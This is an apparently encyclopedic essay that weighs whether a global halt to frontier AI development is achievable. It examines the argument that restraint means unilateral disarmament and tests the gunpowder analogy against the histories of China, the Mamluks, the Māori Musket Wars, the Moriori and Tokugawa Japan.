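# Is a Global Halt to AI Development Realistic? The Gunpowder Analogy and the Problem of Unilateral Disarmament

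## The argument that AI development cannot be stopped

A global halt to AI development is an agreed or enforced stop, for a fixed or open period, to the training of more capable frontier AI anywhere in the world. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Supporters of a halt fear that this work will lead to superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and that its makers will be unable to control it. A common reply, which does not address this danger, is that nobody can stop the technology because any country that stops will lose to one that does not. "One country's slowdown is another's chance to catch up," Chebaro wrote in *Man versus machine in the age of AI*, a newspaper column of September 2026.

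Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Frontier AI gives its holder a large military and economic advantage over those who lack it.
2. Some actor, whether a state or a company, will always want that advantage enough to pursue it.
3. The others cannot detect or punish defection in time. (Defection means continuing development, openly or secretly, while others hold back.)
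4. Restraint therefore amounts to unilateral disarmament, and a global halt will not happen.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a US think tank, calls bans and pauses "largely futile" because many nations will not agree to them. He adds that no major power will restrict itself while adversaries are trying, "either overtly or covertly", to advance their capabilities. Other countries can try to deter an open refusal with penalties, but they have to detect secret violations of an agreement before they can penalize them.

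Some writers reach a similar conclusion without mentioning rivals. The essay "The Future of AI is Already Written" claims that technology determines how societies turn out, according to *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to it. If that were true, even governments that did not fear one another would struggle to hold AI back. But in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged his peers to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is bound to come, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The argument from rivalry is more influential than this determinist one and easier to test.

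### What a halt would and would not stop

Developers train a modern AI model by running enormous quantities of text, images or other data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve. Training uses computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that frontier training currently requires many thousands of advanced chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours a halt. Running a finished model also takes chips, but far fewer for any one task.

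A halt would end the large training runs, but programmers, hospitals and armies could keep using existing models and get more out of them by building better software around them. People could also still write code and have ideas. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* similarly argues that governments cannot prevent people from programming but can prevent training by limiting the supply of chips, which only a handful of companies produce.

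Proposals to stop AI development differ in scope. Barnett and Scher use "Halt" for a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. They distinguish this from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world halt if it chose to, which a person could support without wanting to halt yet. Over 800 public figures have signed a narrower call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it safely and the public consents. That prohibition would permit much frontier work, provided someone could identify where the dangerous part begins.

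*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from AI Impacts, argues that rules against inventing a technology are much easier to sustain than rules against its spread, because once the technology exists, other countries can copy the design and see what it is good for. On that view, halting new training is easier than restricting existing models, but it becomes harder with every capability that developers reach before the halt starts.

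Pacing, as distinct from halting, means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for this in 2026. Both halting and pacing can be unilateral or mutual. In unilateral restraint, which critics call unilateral disarmament, one country or company stops or slows while its rivals remain free to continue. In mutual restraint, rivals stop or slow together, each on condition that the others do. Early in 2026, for example, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, reports the remark and sees no sign that the companies will meet the condition by themselves. Even so, no such conditional offer can fairly be called unilateral disarmament, so an opponent has to show that the condition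 cannot be met.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. A government can end the company race within its borders by law, but that does nothing about the race between the two countries.

### Three conclusions that people run together

People use the same premises to conclude that stopping alone is unwise, that stopping together is unachievable, and that trying is pointless. Each claim needs different support, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the others.

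The argument against one country stopping alone assumes that AI confers a large advantage and that some rival will keep pursuing it. It doesn't matter whether anyone can detect cheating, because there is no agreement for the rival to break. The argument also needs two assumptions that its defenders often leave unstated. The first is that the rival is close enough to overtake the country during the pause. A country that leads by a year and stops for three months would still be ahead. The second is that falling behind is more dangerous than continuing. People who expect the next system to escape control will judge that differently from people who expect it to be a very good programmer.

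The claim that stopping together is unachievable also needs the premise about detection and punishment. If governments could detect a forbidden training run early and punish it heavily, an actor that wanted the advantage might still decide not to pursue it. The premise about willing rivals must also be stronger. Most of the governments that might like to own a superintelligence could not build one, so the argument needs a rival that has the chips, electricity and engineers to reach the frontier and still wants to do so despite the penalties.

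Writers easily move from the claim that no country will stop AI development alone to the claim that countries will not stop together. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar ask whether the world could step away from new technologies through a series of moratoriums, and answer "Unlikely". Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, so he knows the industry's incentives. The book argues that it is hard to see how states or corporations could be persuaded to "unilaterally give up" such transformative powers. That is a good reason to expect no country to stop alone, but it does not settle whether the main rivals would accept a moratorium that binds them all.

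The claim that trying is pointless requires a further premise that is missing from the numbered argument, namely that an attempt which falls short will achieve too little to justify making it. Several people who expect failure reject this. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a 2026 Financial Times column carried by the Irish Times, argues that we should certainly try to regulate AI, though the attempt will in all probability fail. *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* (Geist, 2016) concluded that states must manage the race because it was already under way. Even Thierer, who thinks pauses are futile, says treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses of AI, as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons. Suleyman and Bhaskar end their opening chapter by saying that containment (the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down a technology)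 looks impossible and yet "must be possible", and they later propose ten steps towards it.

Attempting a mutual halt can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, *B* the benefit if it does, and *H* the harm if it fails. The attempt is worth making when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. If the chance of success is one in ten, the benefit must be more than nine times the harm, which it easily is for someone who thinks human survival is at stake.

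However, *C* varies. Talks that collapse waste some diplomatic effort, while a treaty under which one side stops and the other secretly carries on could do as much harm as stopping alone. The case for trying is therefore much stronger if the parties can check on each other before they give anything up. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous benefit also makes almost any policy too easy to justify, so supporters of a halt need some evidence that *p* is more than negligible.

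A further objection is that a halt would be bad even if it were achievable. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay in Persuasion, calls such proposals "unrealistic and ineffectual", but much of its reasoning concerns AI's possible benefits, such as speeding up vaccines against new viruses. Suleyman and Bhaskar likewise warn that technologically stagnant societies tend to collapse. These are serious reasons not to want a halt, but they have no bearing on whether one could be achieved.

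### The gunpowder analogy

Those who think AI development cannot be stopped often appeal to history. They argue that peoples without gunpowder lost to peoples who had it, so a country that gives up AI will lose to countries that have it. This analogy is common but appears to have no canonical author, and the best-known published comparisons between AI and gunpowder make a different claim.

Kai-Fu Lee (2021), a computer scientist and investor, called autonomous weapons "the third revolution in warfare, following gunpowder and nuclear arms". In *We're on the brink of an artificial intelligence arms race*, written for the World Economic Forum in 2016, Kaspersen had predicted that lethal autonomous weapons, once fully developed, would probably transform war as dramatically as those two inventions. Both writers are ranking weapons by how much they change fighting, and the weapons they discuss,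 which select and attack targets without a human operator, need not involve frontier AI. Such a ranking cannot show that a ban would fail, since it includes nuclear weapons, which states have limited in many ways. Kaspersen does call holding back AI "undesirable and possibly unworkable", but she bases this on AI's benefits and the difficulty of enforcing restrictions when the weapon is software, rather than on the gunpowder comparison. The full headline adds that we can curb the arms race.

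Writers who argue that a society falls behind when it refuses a technology tend to cite the printing press. *The Promise of AI*, published by Law & Liberty, argues that the Ottoman Empire fell behind Europe because it delayed printing, and warns that the West could repeat the mistake, since the only question is "by whom" generative AI will be developed. *The Coming Wave* also uses the Ottoman case, as a review from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, notes. The book's opening chapter claims that almost every foundational technology, "from pickaxes to plows", becomes cheaper and easier to use and eventually spreads everywhere.

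The Ottoman example has the same main weakness as the gunpowder analogy. In both, one society lacked a technology that its rivals already had. This supports the premise that a powerful technology brings an advantage and the advice not to be the only one without it. It is very little evidence about what happens when all the leading powers agree not to build something that none of them has yet. The history of gunpowder would count against a mutual halt only if it included rulers who tried together to restrain it and failed, or who might have tried but could not trust one another. The slogan does not establish that there were such rulers, which is a question for historians.

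### Where supporters of a halt disagree with the premises

Few people dispute that today's AI is useful to a state. *Artificial intelligence arms control*, a newsletter post on great-power competition, argues that any great power will need independent, cutting-edge AI for economic and military reasons. The US government appears to agree. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". An article from the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, reports the announcement but doubts that such racing makes anyone safer.

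Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this advantage does not extend to superintelligence. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that no one is close to being able to control such a system, so the first country to build it would die along with everyone else. They call the contest "a race to suicide". On this view, a government that understood the danger would have no more reason to break a ban than to start a nuclear war.

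If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, the premise that AI gives its builder an advantage fails for superintelligence. But governments act on what they believe, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a state might gamble if it thought AI had a 95 percent chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They also want monitoring and, as a last resort, military force against a state that presses ahead, which would be unnecessary if every leader could be relied on to agree with them. A second difficulty is that the models leading up to superintelligence may well confer real advantages, so a government could accept everything they say about superintelligence and still want the model just before it.

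Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, makes a similar case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), which he wrote for RUSI, a British defence think tank. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control and that would strip all states of their sovereignty. He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence on its own soil first and then assemble a coalition. That would begin as unilateral restraint, though by a country that is not one of the two superpowers in the race. Britain would lose less than the United States would, but it would still lose something, because Google DeepMind is based there. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords who also wants Britain to lead, concedes more openly than Browne that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage, but he answers that they could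 lose control of their own armed forces in the process.

The premise about detection divides people differently. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, thought AI weapons might be harder to control than nuclear ones because countries would develop them in secret and gain from each other's ignorance, as MIT Technology Review reported in *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). Brands, in *AI may be good for humanity but very bad for warfare*, considers efforts by the great powers to limit military AI "almost certain to fail". Both were speaking of military applications, and an army can hide a targeting program on ordinary computers. A frontier training run is harder to hide because it needs an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*.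 Barnett and Scher caution that training could become less visible if its methods change. Kissinger's concern about secrecy may therefore hold for weapons but not for frontier training, as long as training stays this large.

### What could test the premises

The history of firearms is relevant to the premise about advantage because it can show how far a lack of guns explains particular defeats and how much time latecomers had to catch up. For AI, the relevant measurements are how many months the leading country or developer is ahead of the next, and what that lead would allow it to do.

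Evidence on whether rivals would be willing to stop AI development comes from weapons that states were able to build but chose to limit or forgo, and from how governments and AI companies have responded when others asked them to slow down. Game theory can clarify their incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but not every race is a prisoner's dilemma. Surveys can show whether voters and experts would support restraint, which affects what leaders are willing to sign.

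Detection is largely an engineering problem. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and what their owners are running on them, and to find a forbidden training run before it finishes. The history of arms control includes both cheats who were caught and cheats who were not. It is also relevant to the claim that trying is pointless, because some agreements failed to stop a weapon but still slowed its spread or restricted its use.

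## How gunpowder spread and what happened to those who lacked it

Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder, probably in the ninth century, while looking for medicines to prolong life. Chinese soldiers were experimenting with it as early as the tenth century, according to a Reed College article on its former student, the historian Tonio Andrade. The first gunpowder weapons burned or exploded. They included arrows with packets of powder, bombs for catapults, and the fire lance, a tube on a pole that sprayed flame at anyone climbing a wall. Craftsmen gradually strengthened the tube, and by the late thirteenth century they were casting the first true guns, metal barrels in which the powder drove out a single close-fitting projectile.

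The recipe reached Europe during the thirteenth century, probably by way of the Mongol empire, though historians have not been able to trace the route. The English friar Roger Bacon described gunpowder in the 1260s, and in 1326 the city of Florence ordered cannon for its defence. The Ottomans, whose empire was then spreading from Anatolia into the Balkans, apparently first used cannon in 1378, at a siege of Dubrovnik.

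Early guns gave their owners only a modest advantage. Even around 1500, a professional archer could shoot six arrows a minute, while a gunner could fire one bullet at most, less accurately. Nobody could reload a handgun on horseback. But a bullet went through armour that stopped an arrow, and a recruit could learn to use a gun in about a week, while an archer needed years of training. Rulers who wanted a large infantry quickly therefore had a reason to buy guns long before guns were better than bows in skilled hands.

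### Why Chinese and European weapons diverged

Andrade's book *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) describes how, over the following centuries, China first led Europe, then fell behind, caught up and fell behind again. Andrade rejects older explanations that blame an inward-looking Chinese culture or credit Western culture. Sempa, in *The Gunpowder Age challenges traditional explanations of the West's military dominance*, identifies Andrade's key factor as "challenge and response", an idea he traces to the historian Arnold Toynbee. In this view, states improve their weapons when they face dangerous enemies and let them stagnate during a long peace.

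The chronology fits this fairly well. China invented and developed gunpowder weapons while the Song dynasty was fighting for survival against its northern neighbours and then the Mongols. The wars that brought the Ming dynasty to power in 1368 produced an army with more guns than any European king could field, and in 1380 the first Ming emperor ordered that one soldier in ten carry a gun. From the mid-fifteenth century to the mid-sixteenth, China was comparatively peaceful and its guns changed little. European rulers fought one another throughout that period, and their gunfounders learned to make longer cannon that shot harder and straighter.

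Andrade gives wall construction as another cause, besides how often people fought. Chinese city walls were banks of rammed earth faced with brick or stone, often ten metres thick or more, and early cannon could do little to them. European walls were much thinner and made of stone. Bigger cannon could knock down a neighbour's castle, so European kings had reason to keep paying for them.

Serious war returned to East Asia from about 1550 to 1700, with the Japanese invasions of Korea and the Manchu conquest of China. Chinese commanders copied Portuguese and Dutch guns and drilled their musketeers, and Chinese and European forces were nearly evenly matched on land. Europeans kept an advantage in warships and in fortresses built to withstand cannon, but in 1662 the Dutch still surrendered Fort Zeelandia, their base on Taiwan, to Koxinga, a Chinese warlord loyal to the fallen Ming.

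The decisive gap between China and Europe opened later. By 1760 China's Manchu rulers, the Qing, had destroyed their last dangerous enemy on the steppe and had no rival of comparable strength. European states meanwhile fought the Seven Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars. They had also begun to apply science to gunnery, starting with the English mathematician Benjamin Robins, who measured the speed of bullets in the 1740s. The Chinese had invented the gun more than five hundred years before the first Opium War, but when Britain attacked in 1839 they were "hopelessly outgunned", according to Reed College.

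A weakness of "challenge and response" is that it is easy to apply after the event, because a historian who sees an army improve can usually find a threat that provoked the change. It also does not explain why frequent war produced better guns in some places and not in others.

### Hoffman's tournament

*The Gunpowder Age* (Hoffman, Inkster and colleagues, 2018) collects five historians' reviews of Andrade's book, which covers roughly 800 years. One of the five, Philip Hoffman of the California Institute of Technology, had already argued in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) that competition alone cannot explain why Europeans pushed gunpowder technology "further than anyone else". He instead explains it with a simple mathematical model of a tournament.

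Two rulers can fight over a prize worth *P*, which may be land, trade or glory. A ruler who enters the contest pays a fixed cost *b* for the army, fleet and tax system that he needs in order to compete at all. He then chooses how much military effort to make, *z1* for ruler 1 and *z2* for ruler 2, and each unit of effort costs him *c1* or *c2*. These unit costs are political as well as financial: a king whose nobles resist taxation has a high one. Ruler 1's chance of winning is his share of the total effort, so his expected gain is

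*P* × *z1*/(*z1* + *z2*) − *c1* × *z1* − *b*.

Each ruler picks the effort that is best for him, given what the other is doing. For ruler 1 this is the point at which one more unit adds exactly as much to his expected prize as it costs, which happens when *P* × *z2*/(*z1* + *z2*)² = *c1*. Ruler 2's condition is the same with the numbers swapped. Adding the two conditions together shows that total effort is *P*/(*c1* + *c2*). Ruler 1 then wins with probability *c2*/(*c1* + *c2*), and once he has paid his costs his expected gain is

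*P*(*c2*/(*c1* + *c2*))² − *b*.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each ruler's unit cost is 1. If both fight, each spends 25 on effort and has an even chance of winning, so his expected share of the prize is 50. With a fixed cost of 10, each nets 15 on average, so both fight and together use up 70 of the 100 they are fighting over. With a fixed cost of 30, each would lose 5 on average, so they do not both fight. One of them may still arm, because he would take the prize almost unopposed and net about 70 if the other stayed at home.

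Changing the unit costs shows how war can occur without much improvement. Suppose both rulers' unit costs are 4 and the fixed cost is again 10. Each still nets 15, so they fight as readily as before, but total effort falls from 50 to 12.5. Hoffman gives roughly this explanation for eighteenth-century India, where rulers fought constantly but found it hard to raise taxes. Now suppose ruler 1's unit cost is 1 and ruler 2's is 3. Ruler 2 would lose 3.75 by fighting, so he stays out, and ruler 1 has no war to spend money on. China was often in ruler 1's position relative to its settled neighbours.

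In Hoffman's model, effort improves technology through learning by doing. Each unit of effort gives a ruler one chance to find an improvement, such as a better gun carriage or a faster drill. The size of each improvement is random, up to a ceiling set by the knowledge of the time. With more chances, the best improvement tends to be larger, and rivals copy it before the next war. If improvements of every size up to the ceiling were equally likely, the best one would average half the ceiling after one attempt, four-fifths after four and nine-tenths after nine. Progress therefore slows unless new knowledge raises the ceiling, as Robins's ballistics did.

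Hoffman argues that gunpowder technology advances rapidly only when rulers fight often, spend heavily on war, rely on gunpowder in particular, and can copy one another's improvements. He checks these conditions against figures for war, taxes, weapon prices and rates of fire. Between 1500 and 1799 China was at war with foreign enemies somewhat more than half the time, about as often as France or England. Nearly all of those wars were against nomads, however, and mounted archers were more useful than cannon for fighting them. Excluding wars against nomads, China was at war about 3 percent of the time. In 1776 the Chinese state collected roughly 8 grams of silver per person in taxes, compared with about 60 in France and 180 in England. In western Europe the price of guns fell relative to that of other goods, and Hoffman estimates that a French infantryman's rate of successful fire rose by about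 1.5 percent a year between 1600 and 1750, or roughly ninefold in total.

There is good evidence that Europe had frequent wars, high taxes and improving guns. The evidence that Hoffman's tournament model explains them is less direct, because he has to infer the value of the prize and how hard it was politically for rulers to raise revenue. The model is useful to the argument from rivalry mainly because of how rulers fall behind in it. They fall behind when they have no rival worth fighting, when their subjects will not pay, or when other weapons work better against their enemies, but no ruler in the model falls behind because he has decided to give up guns.

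### The Mamluks, 1516–17

The Mamluks, who ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250, are often cited as a power that scorned firearms and suffered for it. The core of their army was cavalrymen who had come to Cairo as slaves from the lands north of the Black Sea and the Caucasus, and who trained for years in riding, archery and the lance. The Ottoman sultan Selim I destroyed their state in two battles, in August 1516 and January 1517.

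Yet the Mamluks had guns. Chronicles mention a Mamluk cannon at a siege in 1342, decades before the first Ottoman one. The Mamluks were slower to adopt handguns, which they faced in large numbers in their war with the Ottomans in 1485–91. They still won the major battles of that war, and by 1490 their sultan was sending his own gunners to the front.

In 1516 the Mamluks still lacked the wagon fort, a line of carts chained together with cannon on top and infantry gunners behind. It protected slow-loading gunners from cavalry. The Hussites, religious rebels in Bohemia, had devised it in the 1420s, and the Hungarians copied it. The Ottomans nearly lost a war to Hungarians using wagon forts in 1443–44 and were using their own by 1448. Because the Ottomans learned the tactic in the Balkans, their rivals to the south and east noticed late.

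At Marj Dabiq in northern Syria, on 24 August 1516, Selim placed about 10,000 foot soldiers, most of them with handguns, behind a reported 300 gun wagons. A Venetian consul wrote that the Mamluks had brought 25 to 30 cannon from Egypt. The Ottoman figure is uncertain, because the chronicler Ibn Tulun counted only 30 wagons and 20 wheeled forts when Selim's army entered Damascus that autumn, though he may have seen just part of the artillery. HistoryNet quotes Ibn Tulun's remark that early in the day "the Mameluke army had the upper hand", and that by noon its men were plundering. Then the Ottoman guns opened fire, and the Mamluks and their horses panicked. Another Mamluk historian claimed that each cannon killed 50 to 100 people. With 300 cannon, that would mean at least 15,000 dead, more than twice the 4,000 to 6,000 elite horsemen the Mamluks are thought to have had in the previous century,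 so the claim is better evidence of how much the guns frightened the Mamluks than of how many people they killed.

Guns and betrayal both contributed to the defeat. Kha'ir Bey, the governor of Aleppo, called for a retreat on the Mamluk left and spread a rumour that the sultan was dead, according to The National Interest's *500 Years Ago, This Battle Changed the Middle East Forever*. Selim later made him governor of Egypt. The article still treats Ottoman mastery of military technology as the key factor. Because the Mamluks faced both guns and betrayal in the same battle, no one can say how it would have gone with only one of them.

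Historians also disagree about why the Mamluks had fewer guns. David Ayalon, in *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom*, argued that they were proud horsemen who thought the weapon beneath them. An incident in 1498 supports his view. A young sultan had a squadron of 500 black slaves with handguns, and he allowed its commander to dress like the military elite and marry a white Circassian slave. The cavalrymen killed the commander and about fifty of his men, and the sultan promised to disband the unit.

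Robert Irwin and others reply that the Mamluks wanted guns but could not get enough of them. It would have been wasteful anywhere at that date to take expert cavalrymen off their horses and give them a weapon that a recruit could learn in a week. The sultans did keep raising gun infantry, and in 1503 they sent 500 black slaves with guns to Arabia. But timber, copper and iron came mostly from lands to the north, many of them Ottoman. From 1507 the Mamluks were receiving wood and copper from the Ottomans to fight the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. In 1509 their sultan had stones from Aqaba melted down for copper but got almost none. Two years later he rewarded a man who had discovered saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder, near Karak. Snobbery may have slowed the Mamluks down, but Irwin's side has the better of this argument, because the Mamluks would not have searched their own territory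 for gun metal if they had renounced guns.

The last Mamluk sultan had about five months after Marj Dabiq to copy the Ottoman method. He assembled cannon and 100 wagons at Raydaniyya, outside Cairo, but the Mamluks lost again. Selim had beaten Shah Ismail of Iran in much the same way at Chaldiran in August 1514, but Ismail could withdraw to the Iranian plateau and burn the land behind him. Ismail had 50 gun wagons built on the Ottoman pattern, and in 1528 his successor's army used a wagon fort to defeat the Uzbeks.

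### The Musket Wars

New Zealand offers a better test of the effect of guns alone, because Māori tribes with and without them shared a language, a way of fighting and much the same exposure to European diseases. Some tribes obtained guns from European traders years before others. Between about 1807 and the early 1840s, the tribes fought one another in a long series of campaigns known as the Musket Wars.

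Ngāpuhi were the first Māori tribe to use muskets in battle, and they lost. At Moremonui, in 1807 or 1808, Ngāti Whātua ambushed a Ngāpuhi war party with traditional weapons before it could make much use of its few muskets. Hongi Hika, a Ngāpuhi leader who survived, concluded that he needed many more. In 1820 he travelled to England, and on his way home he acquired several hundred muskets in Sydney.

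In 1821 about 2,000 Ngāpuhi with perhaps 1,000 muskets attacked tribes around what is now Auckland, which had almost no muskets. They took fortified settlements and killed or enslaved large numbers of people. They raided further south in the following years, and in 1825 they defeated Ngāti Whātua, about eighteen years after Moremonui. Estimates of the total killed in the wars run as high as 20,000, from a Māori population of perhaps 100,000. Both numbers are rough because no one counted at the time.

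The advantage did not last. Other tribes grew potatoes, raised pigs and dressed flax to trade for muskets, work that sometimes badly damaged their health. They also rebuilt their forts with trenches for cover from gunfire. By the mid-1830s most tribes had guns, easy victories had become rare and the fighting was dying down. Christian missions and exhaustion probably also helped to end it.

Historians doubt that muskets caused the wars. Angela Ballara's *Taua* traces them to quarrels and obligations of revenge that were older than European contact. James Belich has pointed to the potato, which yielded enough food to send large war parties on long expeditions. Even if both are right, muskets gave Hongi Hika an advantage in 1821. For about a decade, tribes without muskets were in serious danger from tribes that had them, and they usually responded by acquiring their own.

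### The Moriori

The closest historical parallel to unilateral disarmament is the fate of the Moriori, the people of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. According to their tradition, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua forbade killing several centuries before Europeans arrived. Men who quarrelled could fight with sticks but had to stop at first blood.

The Moriori had known of firearms since 1791, when the crew of a British ship shot and killed one of them in a scuffle on the beach. Sealers and whalers later brought diseases that killed many Moriori, and by 1835 about 1,660 remained.

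In November and December of that year, a European ship brought some 900 Māori in two voyages. They belonged to Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, tribes that had left their homeland in Taranaki during the Musket Wars, and they carried muskets, clubs and axes. The first arrivals, about 500 men, women and children, were weak from the crossing, and the Moriori looked after them. When the newcomers began to claim the land, Moriori men met in council. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, arguing that Nunuku had not foreseen such an enemy. The elders answered that his law was a moral obligation, which they could not set aside just because it had become dangerous to follow. The council decided to offer peace and a share of the islands.

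The newcomers attacked before the offer reached them. They killed about 300 of the roughly 1,660 Moriori and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders later listed 1,561 deaths from violence, disease and ill-treatment between 1835 and 1863, and a count in 1862 found 101 survivors.

The Moriori case is strong evidence that restraint can be fatal when an armed outsider does not share it, but weaker evidence about guns. The Moriori had renounced killing altogether, which is far more than giving up one weapon, and the attackers used clubs and axes as well as muskets. No one can know whether resistance would have succeeded, though the Moriori outnumbered the first party of attackers by about three to one. Among the Moriori, the law was a form of mutual restraint. It apparently held for centuries because everyone within reach accepted it, and it failed when outsiders arrived who were not bound by it.

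### How far these cases go

People who cite the defeats of societies without guns have usually chosen those cases because the societies lost. The Mapuche of southern Chile fought the Spanish with lances, captured horses and very few guns. In 1598 they killed the Spanish governor in an ambush, and over the next few years they drove the settlers out of the towns south of the Biobío river. Spain recognised their independence there in 1641, and they kept it until the second half of the nineteenth century. A fair count of how societies with few or no guns fared would have to include peoples like the Mapuche, and nobody seems to have made one.

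Gunpowder was only one of several causes of European conquest. Europeans conquered 84 percent of the globe between 1492 and 1914, according to *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a History News Network interview with Hoffman. In *The Tools of Empire*, Daniel Headrick puts the European share of the world's land at 35 percent in 1800. More than half of the total therefore came after 1800, when Europeans also had steamships, railways, quinine against malaria and eventually machine guns. In the Americas, smallpox and other imported diseases killed far more people than firearms did, and Spanish commanders relied on large armies of local allies.

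Latecomers had widely varying amounts of time to catch up. The Ottomans needed about five years to copy the Hungarian wagon fort, and most Māori tribes caught up in muskets within fifteen years of Hongi Hika's return. The Qing fell behind over most of a century without losing a major war to a European power. A society could usually recover from a late start if it survived its first defeat and had something to trade. The Mamluks had little metal and nowhere to retreat to, and their enemy attacked again within months.

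Most of the losers wanted guns. Mamluk sultans and Māori chiefs went to great lengths to obtain them, and the Qing had made them for generations but let them fall out of date. Only the Moriori had adopted a rule that kept them from fighting back, and it was a ban on killing rather than on guns. Japan's rulers restricted guns after 1600, but Japan was not conquered. None of the defeated peoples had agreed with their enemy that both sides would do without guns.

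## Attempts to restrict firearms, and how far AI resembles gunpowder

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the family of military rulers who governed it from 1603 to 1868, is the usual counterexample to the claim that nobody can hold back a weapon. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese mass-produced guns in the sixteenth century and then went back to the sword for more than two hundred years. Historians of Japan have since rejected much of his account, but the rest is still relevant to a halt to AI.

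### Perrin's thesis

By the traditional account, Portuguese traders landed on the island of Tanegashima in 1543 with matchlock muskets, guns fired by a smouldering cord. The local lord bought two, and by 1545 smiths in three towns were making copies. Japan was in the middle of a century of civil war, so demand was high. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of Perrin's book, repeats Perrin's figures of 10,000 gunners on one side of a battle in 1575 and 40,000 in the army that invaded Korea about twenty years later. The 1575 figure is probably too high, but gunners made up around 30 percent of the Japanese troops in Korea.

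Perrin thought the retreat from guns began in 1603. The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, hated a weapon that let a hastily trained peasant kill a man who had practised swordsmanship all his life. The government took control of gunmaking and allowed very little of it. Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted that in Perrin's account guns faded away without any official ban. The blog essay *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)* quotes Perrin as writing that Japan "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" and succeeded. He took this as proof that people can control technology. Watt was unconvinced, because the retreat happened during a long peace in a closed, feudal country.

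### What the archives contain

*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) reports that Japanese historians dismiss Perrin's argument as having no basis in the archives. Villagers kept guns throughout the period, mainly to hunt and to drive boar and deer off their crops. In the main parts of Kumamoto, a domain governed by a regional lord, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, or nearly one for every two households. Records from the Matsumoto domain for 1687 list more than 1,000 guns in villages and only 200 among the domain's warriors.

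By one estimate, Japan had 150,000 to 200,000 guns, most of them left over from the civil wars. For a population of about 30 million, that is one gun for every 150 to 200 people. Japan did not have many guns, but it was far from Perrin's "almost entirely gun-free" society.

The samurai did not despise firearms. Eight schools of gunnery taught marksmanship as a martial art, like archery, and produced 72 scrolls on it between 1608 and 1621. Ieyasu, the first Tokugawa shogun, had a reputation as an excellent shot, and from 1620 the shogun's New Year celebrations included a ceremonial volley.

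The shoguns restricted guns mostly by licensing them. Villages kept track of the licences, and Enomoto describes a village that refused to renew a man's licence because his neighbours thought him selfish. An order of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and villagers reached an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other, and during protests villagers fired guns only as signals. Many owners evidently ignored the rules. When officials surveyed the domain of Kishū, they registered about 7,000 guns and confiscated another 8,013.

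The shogunate also restricted gunmakers. In 1607 it made Nagahama the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder, and forbade the smiths there to travel to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without telling the government. The most quoted output figures for Nagahama, 53 large and 334 small matchlocks, are of little use because some writers treat them as yearly orders and others as the total for 1625 to 1673. Sakai, the other main gunmaking town, has better records. Its smiths made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and 3,883 in 1653, half a century after the Japanese had supposedly begun to give up guns. Output collapsed only later, and estimates for the years around 1700 range from about 500 guns a year to fewer than 50.

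*Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)* partly defends Perrin. Its author, who admits to being no expert, suspects that historians have moved too quickly from showing that Perrin misunderstood the causes to denying that Japan abandoned guns at all. The gun counts suggest that Japan did keep its guns, but Perrin was closer to the truth about their development. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, states that the muzzle-loading matchlock remained the country's only type of handheld firearm until 1854. The Japanese had known since 1643 of the flintlock, which replaced the matchlock's burning cord with a spark from a flint. A Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but it did not come into general use.

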